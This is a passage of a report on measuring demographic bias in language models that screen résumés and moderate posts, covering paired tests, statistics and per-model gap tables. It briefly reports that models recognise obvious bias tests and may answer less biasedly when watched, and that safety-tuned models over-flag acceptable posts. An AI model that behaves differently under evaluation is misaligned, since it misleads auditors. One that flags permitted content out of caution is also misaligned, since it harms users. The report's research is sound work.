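# Demographic Bias in Language Models Used for Résumé Screening and Content Moderation

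## What differential treatment by a language model means

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Employers use such models to screen résumés, and social media platforms use them to enforce rules on what people may post. Demographic bias here means that a model's decisions vary between protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. Published tests disagree on how large the bias is and sometimes on whom it favours. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because researchers measure different things and call them all bias.

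### One résumé and one post

Suppose an accountant applies for a job at a large company. Her résumé lists her name, degree, professional certificate, two past employers and knowledge of Spanish. Software first breaks the document into fields, and a language model may add a short summary for the recruiter. This step doesn't reject anyone, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the summaries and miss whatever the model left out.

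*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated one way to score résumés, borrowed from search engines. A language model converted the job description and each résumé into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A program then treated each embedding as an arrow, scored each résumé by the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the job description's (1 when they point the same way), and kept the highest-scoring 10%. No one explicitly rejects an applicant who falls just below the cutoff, but no one opens her file either. A small change in her score, whether from her name or anything else, matters only if it moves her across the cutoff.

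An employer can also ask the model for a verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models read a résumé and a job description and answer yes or no to an interview. A recruiter may check such an answer, or the system may act on it alone. More than 30 employers described their practice to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, for its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. Automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The regulator concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The employers who took part had volunteered, and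 the report covers every kind of automation, so it doesn't show how common it is for language models to reject candidates without human review.

A man teasing a friend on Facebook in African American English may use words that a stranger could read as a threat. Checking every post with a large language model is slow and expensive, so platforms tend to give most posts to small, fast models and keep the language model for grey areas such as sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). The teasing post falls into this grey area. If platforms route posts this way, the language model will receive a disproportionate number whose meaning depends on dialect or in-group humour.

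The model can remove the post, leave it up, or flag it for a human reviewer, perhaps with a summary of the thread. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it used language models to screen some posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, which freed its reviewers for other work. If a model wrongly clears an abusive post during this screening, a reviewer may never see it.

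Users can appeal a removal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people remain in charge of the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. It also says that users can appeal the removal of a single post, but it does not promise that a person will decide that appeal.

### How far both uses have spread

The most useful figures for American hiring come from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found AI in the human-resources function of 39% of organisations and in recruiting at 27%. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. Résumé parsing was among the routine uses and matching candidates to jobs among the more advanced ones. (SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.)

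Polls of hiring managers give far higher figures. In a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members by Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder, 87% said they used AI in at least one part of recruitment, and 58% said they used it to screen résumés. Polls disagree on how common it is for AI to reject applicants without human review. In an earlier Resume Genius survey, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% of managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% said that AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them.

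SHRM's 27% is probably the safest figure to use because it counts organisations that have adopted AI for recruiting, while the other polls may well count a manager who pastes résumés into a chatbot on her own initiative as a user. However, none of these surveys separates language models from older screening software.

The available figures on moderation come from one company, Meta. It began testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the models have since replaced about half of all human review requests and that Meta expects AI to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Other technology companies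 are making the same shift, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, but the Board gives no figures for them.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the change has gone well. Employees told the Guardian that the systems wrongly take down posts, particularly in languages other than English, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta answered that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both statements could be true, since an average does not show which users the remaining mistakes affect. Meta says it evaluates fairness before it deploys a model, but the results it released alongside that statement are broken down by type of violation (scams, sexual solicitation,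 impersonation), not by group of user. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, had urged the company to publish how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

### Treatment and outcome

Differential treatment occurs when a model makes different decisions about otherwise identical texts because they signal different demographic groups. A cue is anything in the text that signals the group, such as a name, pronoun, college, club or dialect. Researchers look for differential treatment with a paired test, in which they give a model two inputs that differ only in a cue and compare the decisions. If an accountant's résumé gets an interview under one name and a rejection under another, the two versions form a discordant pair. One such pair proves little, so a statistical test has to show that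 discordant pairs favor one group more often than chance would explain.

The definition is based on a model's decisions rather than its stated reasons because those reasons can omit the attribute that changed the decision. In a loan-approval task, Arcuschin and colleagues varied a sentence about the applicant's religion across 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion. The rest used the same finances to justify opposite decisions.

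A differential outcome is a difference between groups in selection or error rates in real use, whatever the cause. Differential treatment and differential outcomes often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A hypothetical screener ignores names but gives weight to the professional certificate on the accountant's résumé. It advances 60% of applicants who hold the certificate and 20% of those who do not. Group A and group B each send 200 applicants. In group A, 100 hold the certificate, so the screener advances 60 of them and 20 of the rest, 80 in all. In group B, only 50 hold it, so the screener advances 30 of them and 30 of the rest, 60 in all. A paired test that changed only the names would find no difference in the screener's decisions, but group B would still get a quarter fewer interviews than group A.

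The case is less clear-cut than it looks, because a credential can also indicate the applicant's demographic group. Wilson and Caliskan cite Amazon's 2018 disclosure that a recruiting tool it had developed discriminated against graduates of all-women's colleges. A degree from such a college is a credential, but it also identifies its holder as a woman almost as surely as a first name does. The certificate in the example is much weaker evidence of group membership. A difference in outcome becomes a difference in treatment somewhere between these two cases, and no formula determines where.

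A screener can also treat two groups differently while selecting them at the same rate. Suppose it advances 60% of strong résumés and 20% of weak ones under group A names, but 50% and 10% of the same résumés under group B names. Paired tests will show a 10-point preference for group A. Now suppose each group has 200 applicants, of whom 100 are strong in group A and 150 are strong in group B. The screener advances 60 strong and 20 weak applicants from group A, and 75 strong and 5 weak from group B, for a total of 80 from each. An auditor who had only the selection rates would miss the preference. If group B's applicants had applied under group A names, 100 of them would have advanced to an interview instead of 80.

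An employer therefore needs paired tests to find out whether the model reacts to group membership, and records from real use to find out who gets interviews.

### Four measures from one table

The counts below are invented. The hiring rows come from the certificate example, and the moderation rows are for a system that has judged 1,000 posts by each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
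| Applicants advanced | 80 | 60 |
| Acceptable posts | 900 | 900 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Violating posts | 100 | 100 |
| Violating posts missed | 20 | 30 |

The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of candidates advanced from two groups. Group A's share is 80/200, or 40%, and group B's is 60/200, or 30%, so the gap is 10 points. A paired test isolates the effect of treatment on the gap, but when the gap is computed from real applicants, as here, it also reflects differences between the applicant pools. The biased screener with equal outcomes would have a gap of 10 points in a paired test and zero in its records.

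The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the rates are 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75. US regulators have long compared this ratio with a threshold of four-fifths. The same gap in selection rates can produce very different ratios. A 10-point gap between 90% and 80% yields a ratio of 0.89, while one between 12% and 2% yields 0.17. When an employer interviews only a small share of applicants, a gap of a point or two can be a large relative loss for the less-selected group.

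In moderation, the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags. It is 45/900, or 5%, for group A and 90/900, or 10%, for group B. The false-negative rate is the share of violating posts that the system misses. It is 20/100, or 20%, for group A and 30/100, or 30%, for group B. This invented system makes both errors more often for group B, which shows that a group can lose a larger share of its acceptable posts while a larger share of its violating posts stays up.

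An error rate depends on its denominator. Of the 125 group A posts that the system flagged, 45 were acceptable, so 36% of its flags were wrong, although its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that it flagged, is only 5%. Meta's "13 percent fewer mistakes" has no stated denominator and could refer to either quantity. Calculating both moderation rates also requires knowing which posts were acceptable, which in practice depends on human judgement that has its own biases.

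### Where a model could pick up a bias

Evidence from hiring tests does not establish that demographic bias comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The usual explanation, which is plausible, is that the model learns associations in that text, such as those between certain names and certain occupations. Wilson and Caliskan, writing about hiring systems in general, say only that biases from past hiring "likely propagate" into them. Their own experiment measured finished models, so it could not show which stage of training produced a bias. To show that the pretraining text was responsible, someone would have to train one model twice, on texts that differ in those associations, and compare the decisions.

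Human labels are another possible source of differential treatment. Moderation models learn from posts that people have marked as abusive or acceptable, and there is good evidence that these labels depend on who assigns them. Kath and colleagues describe two relevant studies. Hartvigsen (2022) found that annotators agreed only moderately about statements whose toxicity was implicit. Yao (2024) found that annotators inclined to think badly of themselves labelled significantly more messages as harmful, while more rational annotators tended to label the same messages neutral. Labellers' views of a particular group probably also carry over into a model's treatment of that group, but neither study tested this.

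If that step occurs, ordinary quality checks may not reveal it. Meta, for example, compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers tend to read a dialect as hostile, a model with the same tendency would agree with them and be counted as accurate.

Later training adjusts a pretrained model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Zhang in which models tuned on written instructions (Flan-T5 and OPT-IML) labelled too few messages as abusive, while models tuned on human preferences (LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5) labelled too many. The direction of these errors held across several datasets and prompts. Zhang attributes the under-labelling to training data with few abusive examples, and the over-labelling to safety tuning that favours caution. These models are old, and the difference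 is in how much they flag overall, not in whom they flag. An over-cautious model would still do most damage to people whose acceptable posts it rates as borderline, like the man teasing his friend.

### A measured shift and a wrong

So far, "bias" has referred to something countable. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise define it as a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and they distinguish it from unfairness or discrimination, which depends on context. For example, the model QwQ-32B recommended an interview 4 percentage points more often when a résumé showed greater ability in Spanish. That preference is sound when hiring an accountant whose clients speak Spanish, but if the job has no use for the language, the model is giving weight to an irrelevant skill that is more common among Hispanic applicants.

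A model can also be unfair even when a paired test on names shows no difference in its output. The certificate screener treats every name alike, but whether it is unfair depends on whether the certificate is relevant to the job. The law is not limited to intentional discrimination either. According to Wilson and Caliskan's summary, guidance that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published in 2022 held employers responsible for selection procedures that discriminate unintentionally, including those that use AI. That guidance was removed when the Trump administration took office in January 2025, but the underlying anti-discrimination statutes did not change.

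## How a paired test for bias is built and read

Paired tests of language models developed from experiments on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned an African-American-sounding or White-sounding name. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 ads, according to the research centre J-PAL, and chose the names based on their frequency in Massachusetts birth certificates. Because the names were assigned randomly, a difference in callbacks too large to be due to chance had to come from the names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

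Social scientists call this kind of paired test a correspondence experiment. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied it to eight language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). A researcher can submit the same résumé under every name to a model that starts each request afresh, because the model has no record of the previous request. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so experiments on employers compare averages over different résumés.

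### Building the pairs

The researcher first needs base texts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote four pairs of fictional candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. Both members of a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Real applications are more lifelike than invented profiles but harder to clean. An applicant who mentions her husband in an interview may contradict the "Mr." at the top of the file, so Gaebler and colleagues had to remove mentions of spouses and colleges, titles, pronouns, and remarks on appearance before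 adding new cues to race and gender.

The base texts in a paired test have to be borderline cases, because a name can change only a close decision. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés that met every mandatory requirement of the job and most of the desirable ones. Most of the nine models they tested shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting test could not reveal any bias in those models.

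The next step is to check the cues, most simply by asking the model which group the applicant belongs to. In most cases, the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested gave the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had more mixed results in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, although each résumé had a name, a title, pronouns and a line about affiliations. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

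A first name alone can be a very weak cue to race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's first name and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. For names typical of Black Americans, GPT-5.2 answered Black between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 8B between 4.7% and 11.2%. When the prompt stated the user's race, both were right more than 99% of the time. If a test with such names finds no bias, the model may not have linked the names to race. But a cue can also affect a model's answers when the model doesn't infer race from it. OLMo-2 7B never classified a writer of African American English as Black, yet its answers shifted with the dialect more than those of the other two models.

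If a test uses only one name per group, any effect of that particular name looks like an effect of the group. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a test built around a start-up founder's pitch, used three names for each combination of gender and origin. It lists the small number of names among its limitations, along with the lack of any check on how people perceive them. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty per combination. Even with more names, those that signal race also signal social class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how the names in *AgentFairBench* came across and found that perceived class tracked race. A "race gap" in a name-based test therefore reflects everything the names suggest, including class.

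Richer demographic cues introduce more differences besides the one being tested. Keita and colleagues compared male and female résumés that also differed in their adjectives ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women), and the models estimated higher salaries for the men. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on 300 résumés with the same adjectives in both versions. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original salary gap.

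The choice of cue can reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues signalled race through names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clear gaps in opposite directions. A test using only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the result for each separately.

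The researcher then makes a version of every base text for every group, so that no group gets the better applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, accidentally broke this rule in a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, where their schedule tied certain applications to certain names. One rewording seemed to lower Black-named applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the applications with Black names were already weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

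The prompt and the answer format must be the same for both members of a pair. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager, showed it one posting and one candidate, and asked for a single word, yes or no. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. Part of the test is worth repeating with other wordings. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into another language and back to produce four variants, and the gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings changed only modestly.

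The researcher then runs every request and counts the "yes" and "no" answers. The researcher excludes answers that contain neither word, which is harmless only if such answers are equally common for both groups.

### Counting discordant pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the oldest model Gao and colleagues tested, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. The other 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, were discordant. In 953, only the White-named candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. The callback gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

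If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. In 1,396 tosses of a fair coin, heads should come up about 698 times, give or take 19. Here one side came up 953 times. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, turns this comparison into a single number. If b is the number of discordant pairs that favour one group and c the number that favour the other, then

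χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186. Subtracting the 1 corrects for the test's use of a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If names had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 186.

A large statistic doesn't mean a large bias. GPT-3.5-turbo selected about 91% of candidates, and the selection-rate ratio between Black and White names was about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But it rejected so few people that the same gap made its rejection rate about a quarter higher for Black-named candidates than for White-named ones. An audit that reports only one of these figures can make the model look almost fair or quite unfair, depending on which one it reports.

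### Clusters, many comparisons and sample size

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but each job posting is used in four pairs. Suppose a model favoured White names for bank jobs, and names made no difference for other jobs. The four pairs for a bank posting would then tend to agree, so they would carry less information than four pairs from different postings. In the extreme case, where all four always agreed, the 24,024 pairs would carry only as much information as 6,006 independent pairs, and the margin of error would double.

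Gao and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their set, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs for each, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The textbook formula that ignores postings gives the same range to two decimals, so clustering made almost no difference for this model. It could matter far more in a test with a few base texts and many versions of each. The range also leaves out uncertainty from which names happened to be on the lists. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for that by repeating their analysis with each name left out in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

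Testing many models or groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. A researcher who runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm even if no model is biased. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.36% for 14 models. The gaps that Gao and colleagues found for Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash do not meet this threshold, since chance alone would produce gaps at least that large 1.9% and 4.1% of the time. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo meets it easily. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Vohra and Ravikiran applied to their 36 main comparisons, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings that a researcher reports.

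How many pairs does a test need? That depends on the gap it should detect, g, and on the share of pairs that will be discordant, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

A small test that finds no bias is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because it can miss real gaps. When 5.8% of pairs are discordant, as for GPT-3.5-turbo, reliably detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,140 pairs. About 66 of those would be discordant, and they would split about 44 to 22. Detecting a half-point gap takes about 18,200 pairs, because a gap one-fourth as large needs about sixteen times as many pairs. A test with 500 pairs would reliably detect only gaps of 3 points or more, which is about the size of the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues found in any of their 14 models.

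The discordant share is hard to know in advance. The newer models in the same study each produced between 547 and 3,643 discordant pairs. At those rates, detecting a half-point gap would take about 7,100 to 47,600 pairs, so it makes sense to run a small pilot on the model in question first.

### When a model disagrees with itself

Some discordant pairs have nothing to do with the cue. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each unchanged case through a medical decision system ten times. When the system used Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

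Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they used through a commercial service still gave inconsistent decisions 2.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues, who also used commercial services, describe their zero-temperature decisions as deterministic, which is probably too strong. This does not undermine their result, because random changes in decisions are equally likely in either direction. They add to both b and c, which makes a real gap harder to detect but does not create one.

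Random variation between runs causes trouble for audits that report only a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose a model accepts a résumé 70% of the time under one name and 60% under another. Two runs under the first name disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and two runs under the second disagree 48% of the time. One run under each name disagrees 46% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this rate always equals the average of the two self-disagreement rates (here 45%) plus the square of the difference between the two acceptance rates (here 0.1², or 1%). A 10-point preference therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. A high flip rate may come entirely from random variation, and a flip rate no higher than the self-disagreement rates doesn't show that the model is fair. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it takes the direction of each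 flip into account.

A similar mistake can arise with more than two groups. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they first took for a substantial disparity. But chance alone would make it about 2.25 times as large on average, because six random numbers spread wider than two. They now compare the six-group spread with the spread of six identical runs.

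### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

Paired tests of the same model sometimes disagree about which group it favours. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suggested that the question's format could explain this. He gave 14 models written requests for charitable aid under different names. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White ones. If this reversal were general, much of the conflict in the hiring literature would come from differences in test format.

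Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce the reversal in hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage. They took 12 nameless profiles in each field from AgentFairBench and put each under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. In some rankings the four applications were identical except for the name. In others the researchers disguised the test by using applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at every level of quality and in every position in the list.

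The reversal did not appear. The main comparison, fixed in advance, was whether Black-named applicants did better relative to White-named applicants in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, within the range expected by chance.

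Black-named job applicants got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points, about half of what Lukk found. The interval only just excludes zero (0.002 to 0.092). In lending the advantage was almost the same, 0.045 points, with an interval further from zero (0.016 to 0.074). Neither result is statistically significant after the correction, but because the two are so similar, a small real advantage in ratings is fairly likely. It may not matter much in practice. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring advantage in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

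An ordinary test that finds no effect does not rule one out. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added equivalence tests, in which the researcher names an effect size in advance and the data have to show that the true effect is smaller. They used the effect sizes Lukk had published as their limits. The hiring ratings passed narrowly, with a largest plausible effect of 0.084 points against a limit of 0.090. The hiring rankings were at first too imprecise to pass. After seeing that result, they added 12,000 ranked applications, as they disclose, and could then rule out any effect larger than 0.052 places, which is within the limit of 0.067. In lending and triage, their rankings could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so a penalty of the published size could still exist there.

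They also checked whether their analysis could detect bias by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 were about right, but their intervals included zero, and the dispute is about effects that small. Finally, they ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Both effects pointed in the published direction, but their intervals also included zero. Something in the aid requests may therefore produce the reversal, or the difference may lie in how the two studies handled ties.

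A candidate's position in the list affected the ranking about as much as any name did. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings was 0.049. The paper's main claim is that such effects of the test's setup "rival" demographic bias. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because the difference between 0.094 and 0.049 could be due to chance. A test that always lists the White-named candidate first would mix the effect of position with the effect of race, so the order has to rotate.

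#### Models that recognise the test

When a ranking contained one application under four names, the models gave all four the same rank every time. Lukk had similarly found that most models, when asked to divide $10,000 among appeals that differed only in the names, split the money equally in nearly every case. When the appeals also told different stories, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. One explanation is that the models detect an obvious bias test and respond with less bias than usual. Lukk also allows for a simpler explanation, that equal shares are the right answer to equal appeals.

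As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran included some rankings of four applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood, with no difference in race or gender. The models tied these every time too, so the ties are not specific to race. The researchers then showed each model its earlier request and asked what it had been for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious race comparisons and 89% of the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. Identical applications always came with an obvious test, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the ties. Either way, a side-by-side comparison of identical résumés reveals little about how a model will treat real applicants, who are never identical.

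Disguising a bias test seems to keep models from recognizing it. When they answered in their own words, the models described only 2% of the disguised rankings, and none of the single applications, as bias tests. When a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, the figure for disguised rankings rose to 70%. But it was 74% for similar rankings that contained no contrast between groups, which suggests that the option itself prompted the answer. These results are mildly reassuring for tests like that of Gao and colleagues, in which the model sees one candidate at a time and never sees the pair.

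#### What happens when a model may not declare a tie

Chen and Xiao show that forbidding ties can greatly affect the result of a paired test. Their résumés differed only in a closing section on community activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The models could often identify the intended background from this section. Nine models made a total of 41,717 comparisons between two résumés. When the instructions forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first, and the comparison with Anglo candidates gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. That ratio corresponds to winning about 28% of contests between two candidates. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

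In forced choices, models chose a résumé with a neutral closing section over the same résumé without one 64.8% of the time. When the added section hinted at the candidate's background, they chose the longer version between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time. The presence of extra text seems to have improved a résumé's chances more than its content did. A test that adds a cue to only one résumé could therefore make this effect look like favouritism towards a group.

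Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how the models rate the groups. When the models scored résumés one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But some hiring systems do force a choice. An employer who has a model pick one of two equal candidates will get whatever the model does under that instruction, including a strong tendency to pick the first résumé. The audit should use the employer's format, and an employer whose format forbids ties should probably change it.

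### Reading a null result

A test that finds no bias should report the largest effect its data still allow, because null results differ greatly in what they rule out. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models the same medical cases under different races and sexes. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale, which is good evidence of near-equal treatment. For opioid decisions, however, their smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, which would be a very large gap in hiring callbacks.

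A paired test should also come with evidence that it works, most directly by showing that it detects disparities planted on purpose. Repeats of an identical input are just as necessary. In a small pilot with four medical cases and 24 decisions, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and six decisions changed. That alone might have looked like evidence of bias, but five decisions also changed when they ran the original description a second time. They later discovered that one prompt in the original set was worded slightly differently from the rest, and threw out the decisions it affected. Young and Matthews reduced random variation by giving both members of a pair the same seed, the number that starts a model's random choices.

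Even a precise null result describes only the average across cases. If a model favoured women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs to the same degree, the discordant counts b and c would be equal and McNemar's test would detect no bias. Reporting results by occupation as well as overall can reveal these opposing biases, but it requires a larger sample.

A test that finds no effect from changing names does not rule out bias through other cues. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from real applications, both were still easy to infer from what remained, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed.

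A test result can also go out of date. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that companies update the models behind their services without changing the name, so a test run in March may not describe the model in use in September. They recommend remeasuring a model's self-disagreement whenever the service may have changed, and the same reasoning applies to the bias test.

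## Résumé screening when only the name changes

### How human employers respond to a name

Recruiters also treat names differently, so a model's bias should be compared with theirs. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a 50% advantage in callbacks for White-sounding names. According to Gao and colleagues, that was a difference of only about 3.2 percentage points, because employers called back few applicants of any kind.

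A newer and much larger experiment gives a better baseline. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of about 2 percentage points, or 9% more contacts for White names.

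Later papers quote this gap as either 2.1 points, which is the experiment's own average, or 1.6. Gao and colleagues use 1.6 and call it the gap within employers after controls for employer and occupation. But nearly every job received Black and White names in equal numbers, so the 2.1 already compares applicants to the same employer, and such controls should barely change it. The article does report a racial gap of 1.6 points for men under 40 whose résumés list no associate degree, club or pronouns, in a table that breaks down the effect of race by other traits. It also gives 1.6 points as one estimate of how much the racial gap varies from firm to firm. Either figure may explain the confusion, but 2.1 is the number to compare with a language model's results.

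The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Firms contacted men and women equally often overall, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing retailers contacted men about 6 percentage points less often than women, while two wholesalers of durable goods contacted women about 3 points less often than men. The racial gap was also about 1.4 points larger among women than among men.

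### Fourteen models, one word each

Gao and colleagues followed Kline and colleagues' method for names, education and work history, and drew their job postings from a similar mix of firms. In the table below, a positive gap favours White or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% interval excludes zero. The callback rate comes from the race test.

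| Model | Release date given | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
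| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
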